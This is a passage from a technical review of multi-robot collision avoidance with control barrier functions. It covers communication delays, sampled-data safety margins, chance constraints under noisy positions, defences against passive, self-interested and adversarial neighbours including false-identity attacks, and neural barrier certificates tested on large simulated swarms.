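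Swarms of up to 100 drones had no collisions without delay, but collisions started once a round took longer than 125 to 175 milliseconds, with the lowest limit for the largest swarm. The controller sets each drone's velocity directly, and its filter keeps drones 0.70 metres apart, while two drones touch at a distance of 0.30 metres. Dividing the 0.40-metre difference by the relative speed of two drones gives how old their data can be before they risk colliding. A limit of 125 milliseconds thus corresponds to a relative speed of 3.2 metres per second, which is plausible for drones that can fly at 8 metres per second.

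Extrapolating each neighbour's motion at constant velocity let the drones tolerate rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. A small neural network raised this factor to about 2.3, but it lost this advantage when each measurement error lasted for a whole round, as it would on a real receiver. Extrapolation also introduces errors. For example, a velocity computed from two noisy positions 125 milliseconds apart was off by about 1.1 metres per second. When rounds were short enough for the drones to manage without prediction, extrapolation increased collisions.

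Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, also let the delay grow with the number of robots in range. In one of their settings, a message from a robot with nine others in range takes 0.135 seconds on average, during which a robot at top speed moves slightly more than its own radius. They trained neural networks to keep the robots apart, and another network to predict each neighbour's current state from old messages and their ages. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, controllers trained without delay became much less safe when messages were late, and the predictor restored a sizeable part of the lost safety. With longer delays, the controller using the predictor also became less safe when the robots were packed more densely than in training. These safety rates are measured rather than guaranteed, because Ballotta and Talak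 did not formally verify the learned barrier.

### When a wider margin makes things worse

The simplest response to any of these errors is to increase the safety distance. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried this, and in a bottleneck it made collisions more frequent.

*Quadratic Programming for Continuous Control of Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems Under Uncertainty* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how a wider safety margin can make the filter infeasible. In its example, a robot stands midway between two obstacles, 0.71 units from each. With a safety distance of 0.6, it is safe and can move out sideways. If the designer raises the distance to 1 because the motors follow commands imperfectly, the robot is too close to both obstacles, and the filter requires it to move away from each at a speed of at least 0.41. No velocity does both, so the filter has no solution, although the robot is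 in no danger. Wu and colleagues reshape the set of permitted velocities so that the filter keeps a solution and its commands do not jump. They tested this method in simulation and on real quadrotors.

### Commands that change only at intervals

The proof assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant. A computer checks it only at the start of each time step and then applies the same command until the next step, so the condition can fail between checks.

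For example, the filter limits the speed of the robot driving at a wall to γh, where h is the remaining margin. With γ = 5 per second and 20 centimetres of margin, the robot may drive at 1 metre per second. If it holds that speed for 0.25 seconds until the next step, it travels 25 centimetres and overshoots the margin by 5 centimetres, although its command met the condition when the filter chose it.

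The fix in this case is to let the robot use up no more than its margin in one step. With a step of length T, that means u ≤ h/T, so γ must not exceed 1/T. The central computer needed 238 milliseconds per step for a hundred robots, which would limit γ to about 4.2 per second.

In general dh/dt also changes during a step, and the condition needs a further margin. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several. In their best version, the designer finds a number η that bounds how quickly dh/dt can fall during a step. After a time t within the step, h has then lost at most ½ηt² beyond what its initial rate of change would suggest. The filter therefore requires, at the start of each step,

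dh/dt ≥ −(c/T)h + ½Tη

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Working through the step with this inequality gives

h(t) ≥ (1 − ct/T)h(0) + ½ηt(T − t)

Both terms are zero or positive until the step ends, so h cannot become negative at any time during it.

The cost is a strip along the boundary of the safe set, of width T²η/2c in terms of h, inside which the filter forces the robot back. Because the width depends on the square of T, a step ten times shorter makes the strip a hundred times narrower. Older methods instead bound how much the whole barrier condition can change during a step, and their strip shrinks only in proportion to T. Breeden and colleagues calculated the smallest possible strips for a wheeled robot steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units:

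| Step | Earlier published formula | Improved linear margin | Quadratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier formula is correct, but it is useless at a time step of 0.1 seconds because it excludes every position the robot could occupy. In a simulated corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through with the quadratic margin but stopped in front of the gap with the other margins.

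The method needs a finite η, which the 2017 pairwise barrier does not have. The barrier's square root bends more and more sharply as the gap between two robots approaches the safety distance, so a designer would have to use a smoother barrier or keep the robots slightly farther apart.

Motors may also respond late. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) extends the method to a known delay between a command and its effect. Such a delay is easier to handle than a late message from a neighbour, because a robot can calculate where the commands it has already issued will take it.

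### From noisy positions to a linear condition

Luo and colleagues designed their probabilistic certificates for robots whose measured positions are wrong by an unknown but bounded amount and whose motion is subject to bounded disturbances. In their main analysis, the errors are uniformly distributed, meaning every value within the bounds is equally likely.

Let Δ be the true position of one robot relative to another, V their relative velocity, which the commands determine, and R the safety distance. With h = |Δ|² − R², the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh becomes

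2Δ·V + γ(|Δ|² − R²) ≥ 0

Dividing by γ and completing the square gives

|Δ + V/γ|² ≥ R² + |V/γ|²

For any given commands, the condition therefore fails exactly when Δ lies inside a certain circle. If the relative velocity is zero, this is the circle in which the robots are too close. If the robots approach each other, the circle grows and shifts towards the filter's estimate of the neighbour's position.

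The exact value of Δ is not available to the filter, but it must lie within a known box around the measured value. Luo and colleagues require Δ to lie outside the collision circle with at least a chosen probability σ, such as 0.9. This kind of requirement is called a *chance constraint*. If the whole box lies outside the circle, the two robots can always satisfy the constraint by keeping their relative velocity at zero.

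Calculating the exact overlap between the box and the circle is too slow for a controller, so they handle each axis separately. On each axis they replace the measured difference with a cautious value, closer to zero, that the true difference exceeds in size with probability σ. If the robots might overlap along that axis, the cautious value is zero. Calling the vector of these values e, they arrive at

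2e·V/γ + |e|² ≥ mR² + b

where m is the number of dimensions and b covers the largest possible disturbance of the motion. Since e is a known vector at each step, the condition is linear in the commands, and the filter remains a quadratic program. The robots can divide the condition into shares as before.

The factor m makes the condition stricter than necessary. Without noise, the condition as printed keeps two robots in a plane √2 times as far apart as the ordinary certificate does (about 41% farther), although Luo and colleagues describe the two as identical in that case.

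A one-dimensional example shows the effect of σ. Suppose each robot's measured position is off by up to 10 centimetres along the line between them. The measured gap can then be up to 20 centimetres too large, but the full 20 is unlikely because it requires both errors to be at their extremes in the unfavourable directions. The filter subtracts only 11 centimetres from the measured gap when σ = 0.9, but all 20 when σ = 1, which makes the method a worst-case bound.

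In the first simulation, six wheeled robots swapped places at up to 0.1 metres per second, with disturbances of up to 0.07 metres per second. Two robots collided when using the ordinary certificate, which treated the noisy measurements as exact, but none collided when using the probabilistic certificate with σ = 0.9. In another simulation, eleven drones formed a sequence of letters without colliding, with position errors of up to 20 centimetres, a safety distance of 1 metre and less than 2 milliseconds of computing per drone. Fifty random trials with varying numbers of robots were also free of collisions, although this is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6% per trial. Luo and colleagues did not test the method on physical robots.

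### What a 90% guarantee covers

The probability σ applies to one pair of robots at one step, but an operator wants to know the chance that no robots collide during the whole mission. Suppose two robots stay near each other for 10 seconds and their filters run 20 times per second. If the errors at different steps are independent and the condition holds with probability exactly σ at each step, it holds at all 200 steps with probability σ²⁰⁰. The table uses the position errors from the one-dimensional example.

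| σ | Distance subtracted from the measured gap | Chance that the condition holds at all 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 cm | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 17 cm | 13% |
| 0.999 | 19 cm | 82% |
| 1 | 20 cm | 100% |

Adding pairs, like adding steps, lowers the chance that every condition is met. Eleven drones form 55 pairs. If all the drones were close together and σ = 0.9, the chance that every pair met its condition at a single step would be 0.9⁵⁵, or about 0.3%.

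Luo and colleagues are aware of this and give the formula for working backwards from a desired probability for a whole trajectory, but consider the result too conservative and keep the per-step threshold. In the example, 30 close pairs over 200 steps create 6,000 opportunities for failure. For a 99% chance of no failures, the probability of failure at each one must be at most about 1.7 in a million. The filter must then subtract 19.96 centimetres, which is less than half a millimetre below the worst case. When errors are bounded, a probabilistic certificate gains a useful amount of space only if the operator accepts frequent violations of the condition.

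When the condition is violated, h may fall faster than permitted during one step, but a new measurement can correct this at the next, so a collision does not necessarily follow. In the simulations of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, a distance error large enough to use up the whole 40-centimetre margin had a probability of around 1 in 100,000 per measurement. A hundred drones make about 100,000 measurements per second, so such errors occurred roughly once a second. They did no harm because each lasted only 10 milliseconds, during which a drone moves at most 8 centimetres. When each error instead lasted for a whole round of messages, a swarm of 100 tolerated rounds of only 75 to 100 milliseconds, down from 125.

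The independence assumption therefore makes the chance of meeting every condition look tiny, although most of the violations are brief and harmless. It also hides dangerous errors, such as the constant error of a miscalibrated sensor throughout an encounter. If σ = 0.9 and the error never changes, the condition may hold at all 200 steps in 90% of encounters, but in the other 10% the filter can be wrong for the full 10 seconds.

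A worst-case bound on position error avoids these questions because it covers all pairs of robots and all time steps at once, however the errors are related. But the guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the bound. Satellite positioning errors can be far larger than usual near tall buildings, and normally distributed errors have no maximum. Luo and colleagues handle normally distributed errors by cutting off the distribution at a point that depends on σ, so the bound holds only with some probability.

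*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) uses a risk measure to handle random disturbances but assumes that the other robots choose the worst commands available to them. If at least one robot's filter has a solution under this assumption, the safety condition holds for the whole team, whatever the other robots do. However, such a filter may have no solution in states where a centralized filter would.

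## Neighbours that do not do their part

A robot with a feasible filter and perfect information can still collide, because its filter leaves part of the braking to a neighbour that may not brake. A *passive neighbour* keeps its velocity even if that leads to a collision, like a robot whose computer has failed. A *self-interested neighbour* avoids collisions, but does less than its share when it can leave the work to another robot. An *adversarial neighbour* acts to cause a collision or to mislead the others.

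### What each assumption costs

In the running example, where two robots drive straight at each other with a safety distance of 0.5 metres, suppose that the honest robot accelerates away at its limit of 1 metre per second squared. Its neighbour accelerates away at b, which is negative if the neighbour accelerates towards it. The closing speed starts at 2 metres per second and falls by 1 + b every second, so the robots come 2/(1 + b) metres closer:

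smallest safe distance = 0.5 + 2/(1 + b)

| What the neighbour does | b | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fully | 1 | 1.5 m |
| Brakes at half its limit | 0.5 | 1.83 m |
| Coasts | 0 | 2.5 m |
| Pursues at half its limit | −0.5 | 4.5 m |
| Pursues at three quarters of its limit | −0.75 | 8.5 m |
| Pursues at its limit | −1 | none |

A robot that does its part needs an extra metre of space when its neighbour coasts, because the neighbour never stops. The robot has to brake to a standstill and then back away until it matches the neighbour's speed.

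No distance is enough to prevent a collision with a pursuer that has equal acceleration, because the two accelerations cancel and the robots keep closing at 2 metres per second. Dodging sideways doesn't help if the pursuer can copy the honest robot's acceleration at once, since their relative velocity then never changes.

These figures ignore speed limits. If both robots have a top speed of V metres per second, a distance of 0.5 + 2V metres is enough. At V = 1 this is 2.5 metres, because the pursuer is already at top speed and is no more dangerous than a coasting robot. At V = 2 it is 4.5 metres. But if the pursuer's top speed is even slightly higher than the honest robot's, and both move along a line, the pursuer catches up from any distance.

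### When an honest robot trusts the wrong neighbour

Suppose the honest robot uses half shares with gain 1, its task controller keeps commanding 1 metre per second, and its neighbour coasts. In a step-by-step calculation, the pair leaves its safe set when the robots are about 90 centimetres apart. The honest robot brakes fully from there, but the gap is still closing at about 0.9 metres per second when it reaches the half-metre minimum.

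A self-interested neighbour can exploit the same arrangement without a violation and in effect take the right of way. It holds its speed until the distance is 90 centimetres and then brakes as hard as it can, which is just enough. By the time it starts braking, the honest robot has already slowed to about 0.25 metres per second.

Two self-interested robots that each wait for the other must brake fully at 1.5 metres. If one reacts a tenth of a second late, they end up about 10 centimetres too close. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* describes where such mixed motives arise, including factories with robots of several brands and roads shared by automated and human-driven vehicles.

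A robot that does not yield can also cause a violation between two others. Suppose robot 1 drives along a narrow corridor at a steady 1 metre per second. Robot 2 stands still 1 metre ahead of it, and robot 3 stands still 1 metre beyond robot 2. Robot 2 can escape by accelerating away at its limit for one second, which keeps it exactly half a metre from robot 1. But this takes it towards robot 3, whose filter supplies only half of any separating acceleration and leaves the other half to robot 2. With a gain of 1, robot 3 starts to move only after about 0.4 seconds, and the gap between robots 2 and 3 shrinks to about 35 centimetres.

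Robot 1 never comes too close to any other robot, and robot 3 sees the honest robot 2 as a pursuer. A record of whether each robot met its own conditions would still show that robot 1 broke its condition before robot 2 did. If robot 3 had a wall directly behind it, robots 2 and 3 could not keep every gap above half a metre while staying within the corridor.

### Taking on the whole duty

An honest robot can stop relying on its neighbour by assuming the worst command that the neighbour's limits allow. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, build a *robust barrier* condition on this idea. Each robot's command contributes to dh/dt, and they require

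honest contributions + lowest possible adversarial contributions ≥ −κ(h) + η

A linear program finds the lowest contribution each adversary can make to the condition. Because the condition includes this worst case, it also covers any other command an adversary could issue, such as coasting. The margin η covers disturbances and changes in the state between control steps, including when the steps are irregularly timed.

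The theorem guarantees that the honest robots do not collide with each other, with the adversaries or with fixed obstacles, as long as they start safe and always find commands that meet the condition. It does not guarantee that they complete their tasks. The guarantee excludes collisions between two adversaries because the honest robots cannot control them.

The theorem also assumes that the honest robots know which robots are adversarial. *Beyond Robustness (2021)*, a survey of resilient multi-robot systems, also notes this assumption. In the decentralized version, each honest robot broadcasts its command and relies on the latest commands received from the others. If two robots update at the same time, each may brake less because the other's latest command was to brake, even though the other is about to brake less too.

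Usevitch and Panagou leave open the harder problem of whether a safe command will always exist. They give two examples where none does, one in which adversaries surround an honest robot and one in which they pin it against an obstacle. When a filter is infeasible, the robot uses the command that raises dh/dt the most. This is enough if, everywhere in a strip along the inside of the boundary, the honest robots can raise dh/dt by more than the adversaries can lower it, with a margin that includes η. For a single pair, the honest robot therefore has to be the stronger of the two.

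Their simulations gave the honest robots this advantage. In one, three honest wheeled robots drove in formation past obstacles while two adversaries, which could move and turn only half as fast, each chased the nearest honest robot. The honest robots stayed safe throughout, but when the same simulation ran with η = 0, they briefly violated the safety condition.

In the other simulation, four adversaries chased four honest double integrators in three dimensions, among ten obstacles. The adversaries had three quarters of the honest robots' acceleration and top speed, and they had access to their targets' positions and velocities but not their commands. Again there was no violation. For robots moving on a line with no speed limits, this difference in acceleration would raise the safe distance in the running example to 8.5 metres. Usevitch and Panagou show one run of each scenario, so the simulations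 illustrate the theorem but do not measure how often a safe command exists.

*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the approach to barriers whose value is a matrix instead of a number. The state is safe when the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. One such barrier can express requirements that are awkward to write as a single number, for example that at least three of five conditions hold. The theorem again guarantees that the state stays in the safe set, provided that the honest robots always have a command that withstands the adversaries. All robots must also update their commands at the same moments. The paper contains no simulations.

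The matrix version defines an adversary's command as the one that minimizes a matrix, but there may be no such command, because sometimes neither of two matrices is smaller than the other. For instance, when an adversary between two honest robots accelerates towards one, it lowers the margin for that robot and raises the margin for the other, so no command is worst for both. In such cases the theorem does not clearly cover everything an adversary could do, a gap that the earlier version does not have.

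### The encounter as a pursuit game

The smallest safe distances in the table come from a simple game in which one robot tries to keep the gap open and the other tries to close it. Both robots' best moves are obvious on a line, but the designer has to solve for them when there are turns, speed limits or obstacles.

In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998) calculated the largest set of starting states from which an aircraft can maintain separation despite uncertainty about what the other aircraft will do. They worked through manoeuvres that change speed and heading.

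*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the general method. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest distance the pair will ever reach if the honest robot acts to maximize that distance and its opponent acts to minimize it. A program starts with the current distance at every point on a grid of states and works backwards in time. At each point, it finds the honest robot's command that gives the highest value a moment later against the opponent's most damaging reply. It keeps the lower of this value and the current distance, and repeats until the values stop changing. If a state's value is below the safety distance, the opponent can force the pair closer than that distance whatever the honest robot does.

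Apart from grid errors, the result is the true boundary of the states from which the honest robot can still escape. A braking-distance formula finds this boundary only in simple cases. The value function can also serve as a barrier function, so the hard calculation can happen before the robots start moving.

The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of robots. Two double integrators in a plane need four numbers to describe their relative position and velocity. At 100 grid points per number, the grid has 100 million points, which is manageable. A third robot adds four more numbers and raises the total to 10¹⁶ points. Storing one byte for each would take 10 petabytes.

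Designers can instead solve the game for each pair of robots and combine the results, but several neighbours can again leave a robot with no permitted command. Games between self-interested robots, each with its own goal, are also hard to solve. Rostomyan and colleagues consider solving them too slow for real-time control, because each robot's best plan depends on the plans of all the others.

### Noticing that a neighbour is not braking

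A robot could treat each neighbour as cooperative until it detects otherwise. With fixed shares, neighbour j must have an acceleration away from robot i of at least σj r, so i can check this by measuring j's acceleration after each step. If j falls short, i can raise its own share to 1 and base its barrier on its own braking alone.

In the running example, with half shares and gain 1, a neighbour driving at constant speed first breaks its condition when the two robots are about 2.9 metres apart. The honest robot can still avoid a violation by itself until they are about 2.4 metres apart, so it has only about a quarter of a second to notice. By then a cooperative neighbour would have slowed by only about 6 centimetres per second. The honest robot has to detect this difference with sensors whose errors may be much larger, as with the drones whose velocity estimates were off by more than a metre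 per second.

With gain 8, the honest robot always detects a passive neighbour too late in this head-on encounter. The neighbour doesn't have to act until the robots are about 2.2 metres apart, so before that a passive neighbour behaves exactly like a cooperative one. But if the honest robot has also kept its speed, it needs 2.5 metres to avoid a collision on its own.

To avoid a collision when a neighbour suddenly stops cooperating, a robot must therefore stay in states from which it could escape without help, always keeping the distances required for a coasting neighbour. Detection can still distinguish a coasting neighbour from a pursuer and show which robots need extra room in the next encounter.

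Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems*, address the assumption that honest robots already know who the adversaries are. Their detector combines measures of each agent's behaviour with a critical region defined for the system's operation. They claim that it identifies adversarial agents and keeps the intact ones safe at all times, while the agents have tasks with requirements on place and time. This guarantee against collisions is stronger than detection alone because the system must recognize an adversary while the intact agents can still respond.

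A milder response is to change the gain instead of the share. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions (2023)* adapts the permitted rate of approach during operation, and related work by Panagou and colleagues ties this rate to trust in neighbours that may not cooperate. Lowering the gain for a less trusted neighbour makes the cooperating robot brake earlier, but it does not change the boundary of the safe set, which still depends on both robots braking. A robot whose neighbour may not cooperate therefore needs a different barrier as well as a lower gain.

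False alarms are also likely in a crowd. An honest robot breaks its condition whenever its filter is infeasible. In the corridor, robot 2 appears to robot 3 to be attacking. If robots stop cooperating with any neighbour they see break its condition, one defector can cause honest robots to stop cooperating with each other.

### False messages and invented identities

Within sensor range, a robot can check a neighbour's reported position and velocity against its own measurements. The rules for dividing collision avoidance between robots also require information it cannot measure, such as the neighbour's acceleration limits, bids and intended velocity.

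When shares are proportional to braking power, a neighbour that understates its acceleration limit does less of the avoiding, but the pair stays safe. If it reports 0.25 instead of 1, the honest robot does 80% of the avoiding. Overstating the limit is dangerous. If the neighbour reports 4, the honest robot does only 20% and calculates that the pair needs no more than 0.9 metres instead of 1.5.

Wang and colleagues estimate a neighbour's limit from its measured acceleration. This guards against overstated limits, but it cannot show whether the neighbour will brake when needed. In an auction, a robot can avoid a duty by bidding infinity, as if it were unable to carry it out.

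An attacker can also invent robots, a form of what computer security calls a *Sybil attack*, in which one attacker uses many false identities. Each invented robot adds a pairwise condition to the filter of every robot that accepts the false report. If a stationary robot receives reports of two invented robots 1.05 metres away, approaching from opposite sides at 1 metre per second, its filter has no solution under half shares. The robot then brakes or stays where it is, so the attacker can halt it without moving anything.

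A robot could stop this attack by ignoring every neighbour that its sensors cannot confirm, but it would then also ignore an honest warning from a robot around a blind corner. As a compromise, it can slow down for an unconfirmed report and discard the report once its sensors have a clear view of the reported place and find nothing there. Robots can also compare what they see, but this helps only if the attacker does not control most of the observers.

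### How many adversaries a network can bear

Robots often agree on a common value, such as a heading, by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours'. A single adversary that never changes its value can pull the whole team towards that value. Researchers at the University of Michigan define resilience as completing the mission safely even if adversaries send malicious data over compromised links.

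Cavorsi, Capelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions*, protect agreement among robots by controlling where they move. The robots use an existing rule for up to F adversaries, in which each robot discards up to F of the highest received values above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own, then updates its value using the rest. The honest robots then agree on a value within the range of their own starting values.

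The rule needs a network with enough redundant links. Checking this requirement exactly is computationally intractable for large networks, so Cavorsi and colleagues use a sufficient condition based on the *algebraic connectivity* λ₂, a number that grows as the network becomes better connected. The network has enough links if λ₂ > 4F, which leads to the barrier function

h = λ₂ − 4F − ε

where ε is a small positive constant. Links weaken with distance, so the filter keeps h positive by keeping the robots close together. Because λ₂ cannot exceed the number of robots N, the method works only for F < N/4. A team of twenty can tolerate at most four adversaries, and a team of four cannot tolerate any.

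The guarantee therefore concerns whether the honest robots reach agreement. Collision avoidance is an additional constraint in the same quadratic program, which the theorem assumes always has a solution. The program also chooses velocities for all N robots, so the proof covers an adversary that sends false values but moves as commanded, not one that rams its neighbours.

Staying close together can conflict with getting past obstacles. Cavorsi and colleagues derive a formula for the largest obstacle that a team can pass on both sides while remaining sufficiently connected. If a link has strength 1 at zero distance, twenty robots can split around an obstacle about 70% as wide as their communication range when F = 1, but only 28% as wide when F = 4. In a narrow corridor, the robots have to line up, which can make the required connectivity impossible.

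A second version of Cavorsi and colleagues' controller treats resilience as a preference, so the robots can give it up briefly to get through a corridor. During that time, an adversary can influence the agreement. The researchers tested their controllers in simulation and on hardware, including 20 trials in which robots had to agree on a heading while avoiding obstacles and each other.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks (2025)* has each robot use local information to maintain the network's resilience. Computing λ₂ requires knowledge of the whole network, and data relayed by other robots is unreliable when some of them may send false information. The guarantee again concerns agreement, so a team that may also face physical attacks needs a separate robust barrier against collisions.

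### Caution against movement

If every robot assumes that its neighbours will coast, robots driving head-on at 1 metre per second need 2.5 metres between them instead of 1.5. With that spacing in all directions, a given floor holds only about a third as many robots. The robots can also keep the 1.5-metre spacing if they slow to about 0.7 metres per second. If every robot instead assumes that a neighbour may pursue it with half its own acceleration, the spacing rises to 4.5 metres and the floor holds a ninth of the original number.

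The loss is greater in crowds than these figures suggest, because each robot also reacts to dangerous moves that its neighbours could make but never do. This can cause deadlock, as it did in simulations by Kim and colleagues, where large teams of robots that assumed the worst case stopped moving.

Other robots can also exploit a cautious robot that always does all the braking. A self-interested robot never has to brake for it, and an adversary can force it to move in any direction. Robust barriers thus protect the cautious robot from collisions but make it easier to obstruct.

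What to assume about a neighbour depends on who controls the robots. In a closed warehouse where one operator maintains every machine, the main concern is sudden failure. The distances for a coasting neighbour cover a failed robot that keeps rolling, and the operator can shorten them if failed robots brake automatically. Where strangers' robots share the floor, a designer has to allow for coasting and false reports, and also for pursuit if someone might gain from a crash. The defences against pursuit work reliably only when the honest robots are faster or stronger than the attackers, which the designer of the honest robots cannot control.

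## Barrier functions learned by neural networks for large teams

The braking-distance formula assumes robots that can accelerate equally well in every direction. A car has to steer and a drone has to tilt to change direction, so designers need a new barrier for each kind of machine. There is no systematic way to derive one by hand that also respects the limits of the machine's motors. Sum-of-squares programming, an optimization method, automates the search for polynomial barriers, but *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials.

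The 2017 certificate models an obstacle as a circle of known radius, but a robot with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, detects only the points where its beams hit something. A hand-derived filter then needs one condition per beam, or up to 32 per robot in a plane and 130 in three dimensions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Acceleration limits can also leave a team with no permitted command, even when the robots are double integrators and every pair is safe.

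In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use simulated encounters between robots to train two neural networks, one as the barrier function h and the other as the controller.

### Training the barrier and the controller together

Both networks take a robot's own state and what it observes of its neighbours. One outputs h and the other a command. A program simulates a small team under the current controller, records the states it passes through and labels some of them safe or unsafe. It then adds up three penalties, where m is a small margin and γ is the gain:

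- for each safe state, max(0, m − h)
- for each unsafe state, max(0, m + h)
- for each step, max(0, m − dh/dt − γh)

The penalties are zero when h is clearly positive on the safe states, clearly negative on the unsafe ones, and never falls faster than the barrier condition permits. All three conditions are necessary. For example, a network that outputs the same positive number everywhere meets the barrier condition but classifies collisions as safe.

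The program estimates dh/dt from the change in h between two simulated steps. If h falls from 0.50 to 0.47 in one step under the GCBF+ settings (m = 0.02, γ = 1 and steps of 0.03 seconds), dh/dt is −1. The condition requires at least −0.5, so the penalty is 0.02 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.52. The optimizer can reduce the penalty by changing the controller so that the robot brakes harder, or by changing the barrier so that h falls earlier and more gently. The program adjusts both networks, simulates the team again with the new controller, and repeats.

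Because dh/dt also depends on how the neighbours move, the optimizer adjusts their controllers too. The robots learn to divide the work of avoiding collisions without being assigned explicit shares. Qin and colleagues compare the result to a contract among the robots. The contract holds only if the neighbours run the controller from training, so a passive neighbour invalidates it, as it would a hand-derived certificate.

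Because the robots also have to reach their goals, Qin and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the nominal command. This penalty conflicts with the safety penalties whenever the nominal command is dangerous, so the total cannot reach zero and the designer has to tune the weight of each penalty. GCBF+ removes this conflict by running a central safety filter with the current learned barrier during training and teaching the controller to imitate the filter's commands.

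To label a state, GCBF+ simulates the current controller for 32 more steps, about one second. It labels the state safe if the robot avoids collisions throughout, unsafe if the robot is already in a collision, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. Distance alone is not enough to label a state safe. In the running example, two robots 1.2 metres apart and closing head-on at 2 metres per second have not collided, but they can no longer stop in time. A label based only on distance would require a positive h there, and no controller could then meet the barrier condition.

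This is still an approximation, because a collision may happen after the simulated second ends. When Zhang and colleagues looked only 4 steps ahead, the robots became less safe. With 64 steps, every robot stayed safe, but 2% did not reach their goals. Training took about three hours on one desktop computer, and the finished controller needs 1.5 megabytes of memory on each robot.

### Networks that accept any number of neighbours

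An ordinary network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of neighbours around a robot changes. Qin and colleagues handle this with *max pooling*. Their network turns each neighbour's state into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest value at each position across all the lists. The result has the same length for two neighbours as for twenty, and the order of the neighbours does not affect it.

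In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) object that this design does not distinguish robots from obstacles. The robots are too cautious if the network treats every neighbour as an obstacle, and they crash into obstacles if it treats obstacles as robots that will give way. Their *graph control barrier function* represents robots and lidar hit points as nodes of a graph, marked by type. Links connect each robot to every node within its sensing radius and carry information such as relative position and velocity.

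The network combines the links by *attention*. It computes a list of features and an importance score for each neighbour, converts the scores into nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the features. A final network turns this sum into h. If a neighbour's weight fades to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, that neighbour can drop out of range without causing a jump in h that would make the estimate of dh/dt meaningless.

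GCBF+ uses this property to prove that a single graph barrier keeps a team safe if it satisfies the barrier condition in every possible neighbourhood and is unaffected by neighbours at the edge of the sensing radius. The theorem holds for teams of any size because only a limited number of robots can fit around each robot without colliding.

The theorem assumes a barrier that is valid in every neighbourhood, and training on a small team cannot establish this. In the GCBF+ tests, the sensing radius is 0.5 units and the minimum separation is 0.1 units, so more than 80 other robots can fit within one robot's sensing range. Zhang and colleagues trained with eight robots, so no robot had more than seven others around it during training. They also observed the weights fading in test runs, but nothing in the training enforces this.

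### Safety and success in large teams

Qin and colleagues trained with 8 drones and tested with up to 1,024. During the tests, whenever a command from the controller broke the learned barrier condition, the program adjusted it step by step until it met the condition or reached a maximum number of attempts. The table gives the results in a simulated maze. The safety rate is the average share of time that a drone spends outside the minimum distance.

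| | 4 drones | 8 drones | 32 drones | 1,024 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate with corrections | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.87% | 99.56% |
| Safety rate without corrections | 99.99% | 99.99% | 98.69% | 97.41% |
| Steps that needed correcting | 1.5% | 9.6% | 14.2% | 16.6% |

These rates make the drones seem safer than they are. With 1,024 drones, a rate of 99.56% means that on average four or five are too close to something at any moment. With 32 drones over 7,000 steps, 99.87% means that each drone spends about nine steps in danger on average, so every drone could have had a collision. Zhang, Garg and Fan call this way of counting slightly misleading when they discuss another method that uses it.

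Qin and colleagues compared their method with three reinforcement-learning methods, in which controllers learn by trial and error from rewards. For drones, they also compared it with a path planner. Their method was the safest with 32 robots. A run with 32 drones took about 200 seconds. They estimate that the hand-derived filter of Chen, Singletary and Ames, which simulates a fallback manoeuvre at every step, would take more than 70 hours.

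Zhang and colleagues evaluated their 2023 graph barrier by a stricter measure, the *success rate*, which is the share of robots that reach their goals without a collision. They trained it with 16 robots and tested it with up to 1,024 in a plane and 4,096 in three dimensions. Above 1,000 robots, its success rate stayed at or above 50%, while the rates for Qin and colleagues' method and MAPPO, a reinforcement-learning method, fell close to zero.

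Team size is a poor measure of how hard the task is, because each robot reacts only to its neighbours. The 4,096 drones flew in a cube with sides of 16 units and had a sensing radius of half a unit. If spread evenly, each drone would have only about half a neighbour within range on average, which helps to explain why their success rate hardly fell. In another test, the researchers enlarged the space along with the team and limited each robot's journey to 4 units, to keep the number of encounters per robot constant. The success rate never fell below 97.1%. In crowded spaces or on long journeys, the success rate fell considerably, at least for robots moving in a plane.

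The tests of GCBF+ are harder in this respect. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 8 robots in a square of 4 by 4 units, where each robot has on average about a third of a neighbour within range. They tested it with up to 1,024 double integrators in a square of 8 by 8 units, where the average is about twelve. Across the robot models, the share of robots that never collided stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 robots, so up to about 200 robots in a team of 1,024 could have collided.

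They averaged each result over 96 runs and compared GCBF+ with several other methods:

- InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method, brought nearly all robots to their goals but had many more collisions in dense teams. For simulated cars and realistic drones, its success rate was about 45% lower.
- Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, also brought nearly all robots to their goals. It was much less safe because it assumed that neighbours would keep their velocity.
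- Decentralized hand-derived filters with a low gain were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer robots arrived. With a higher gain, the filters ran into the acceleration limits and the robots collided. These tests stopped at 256 robots because one computer had to simulate them all.
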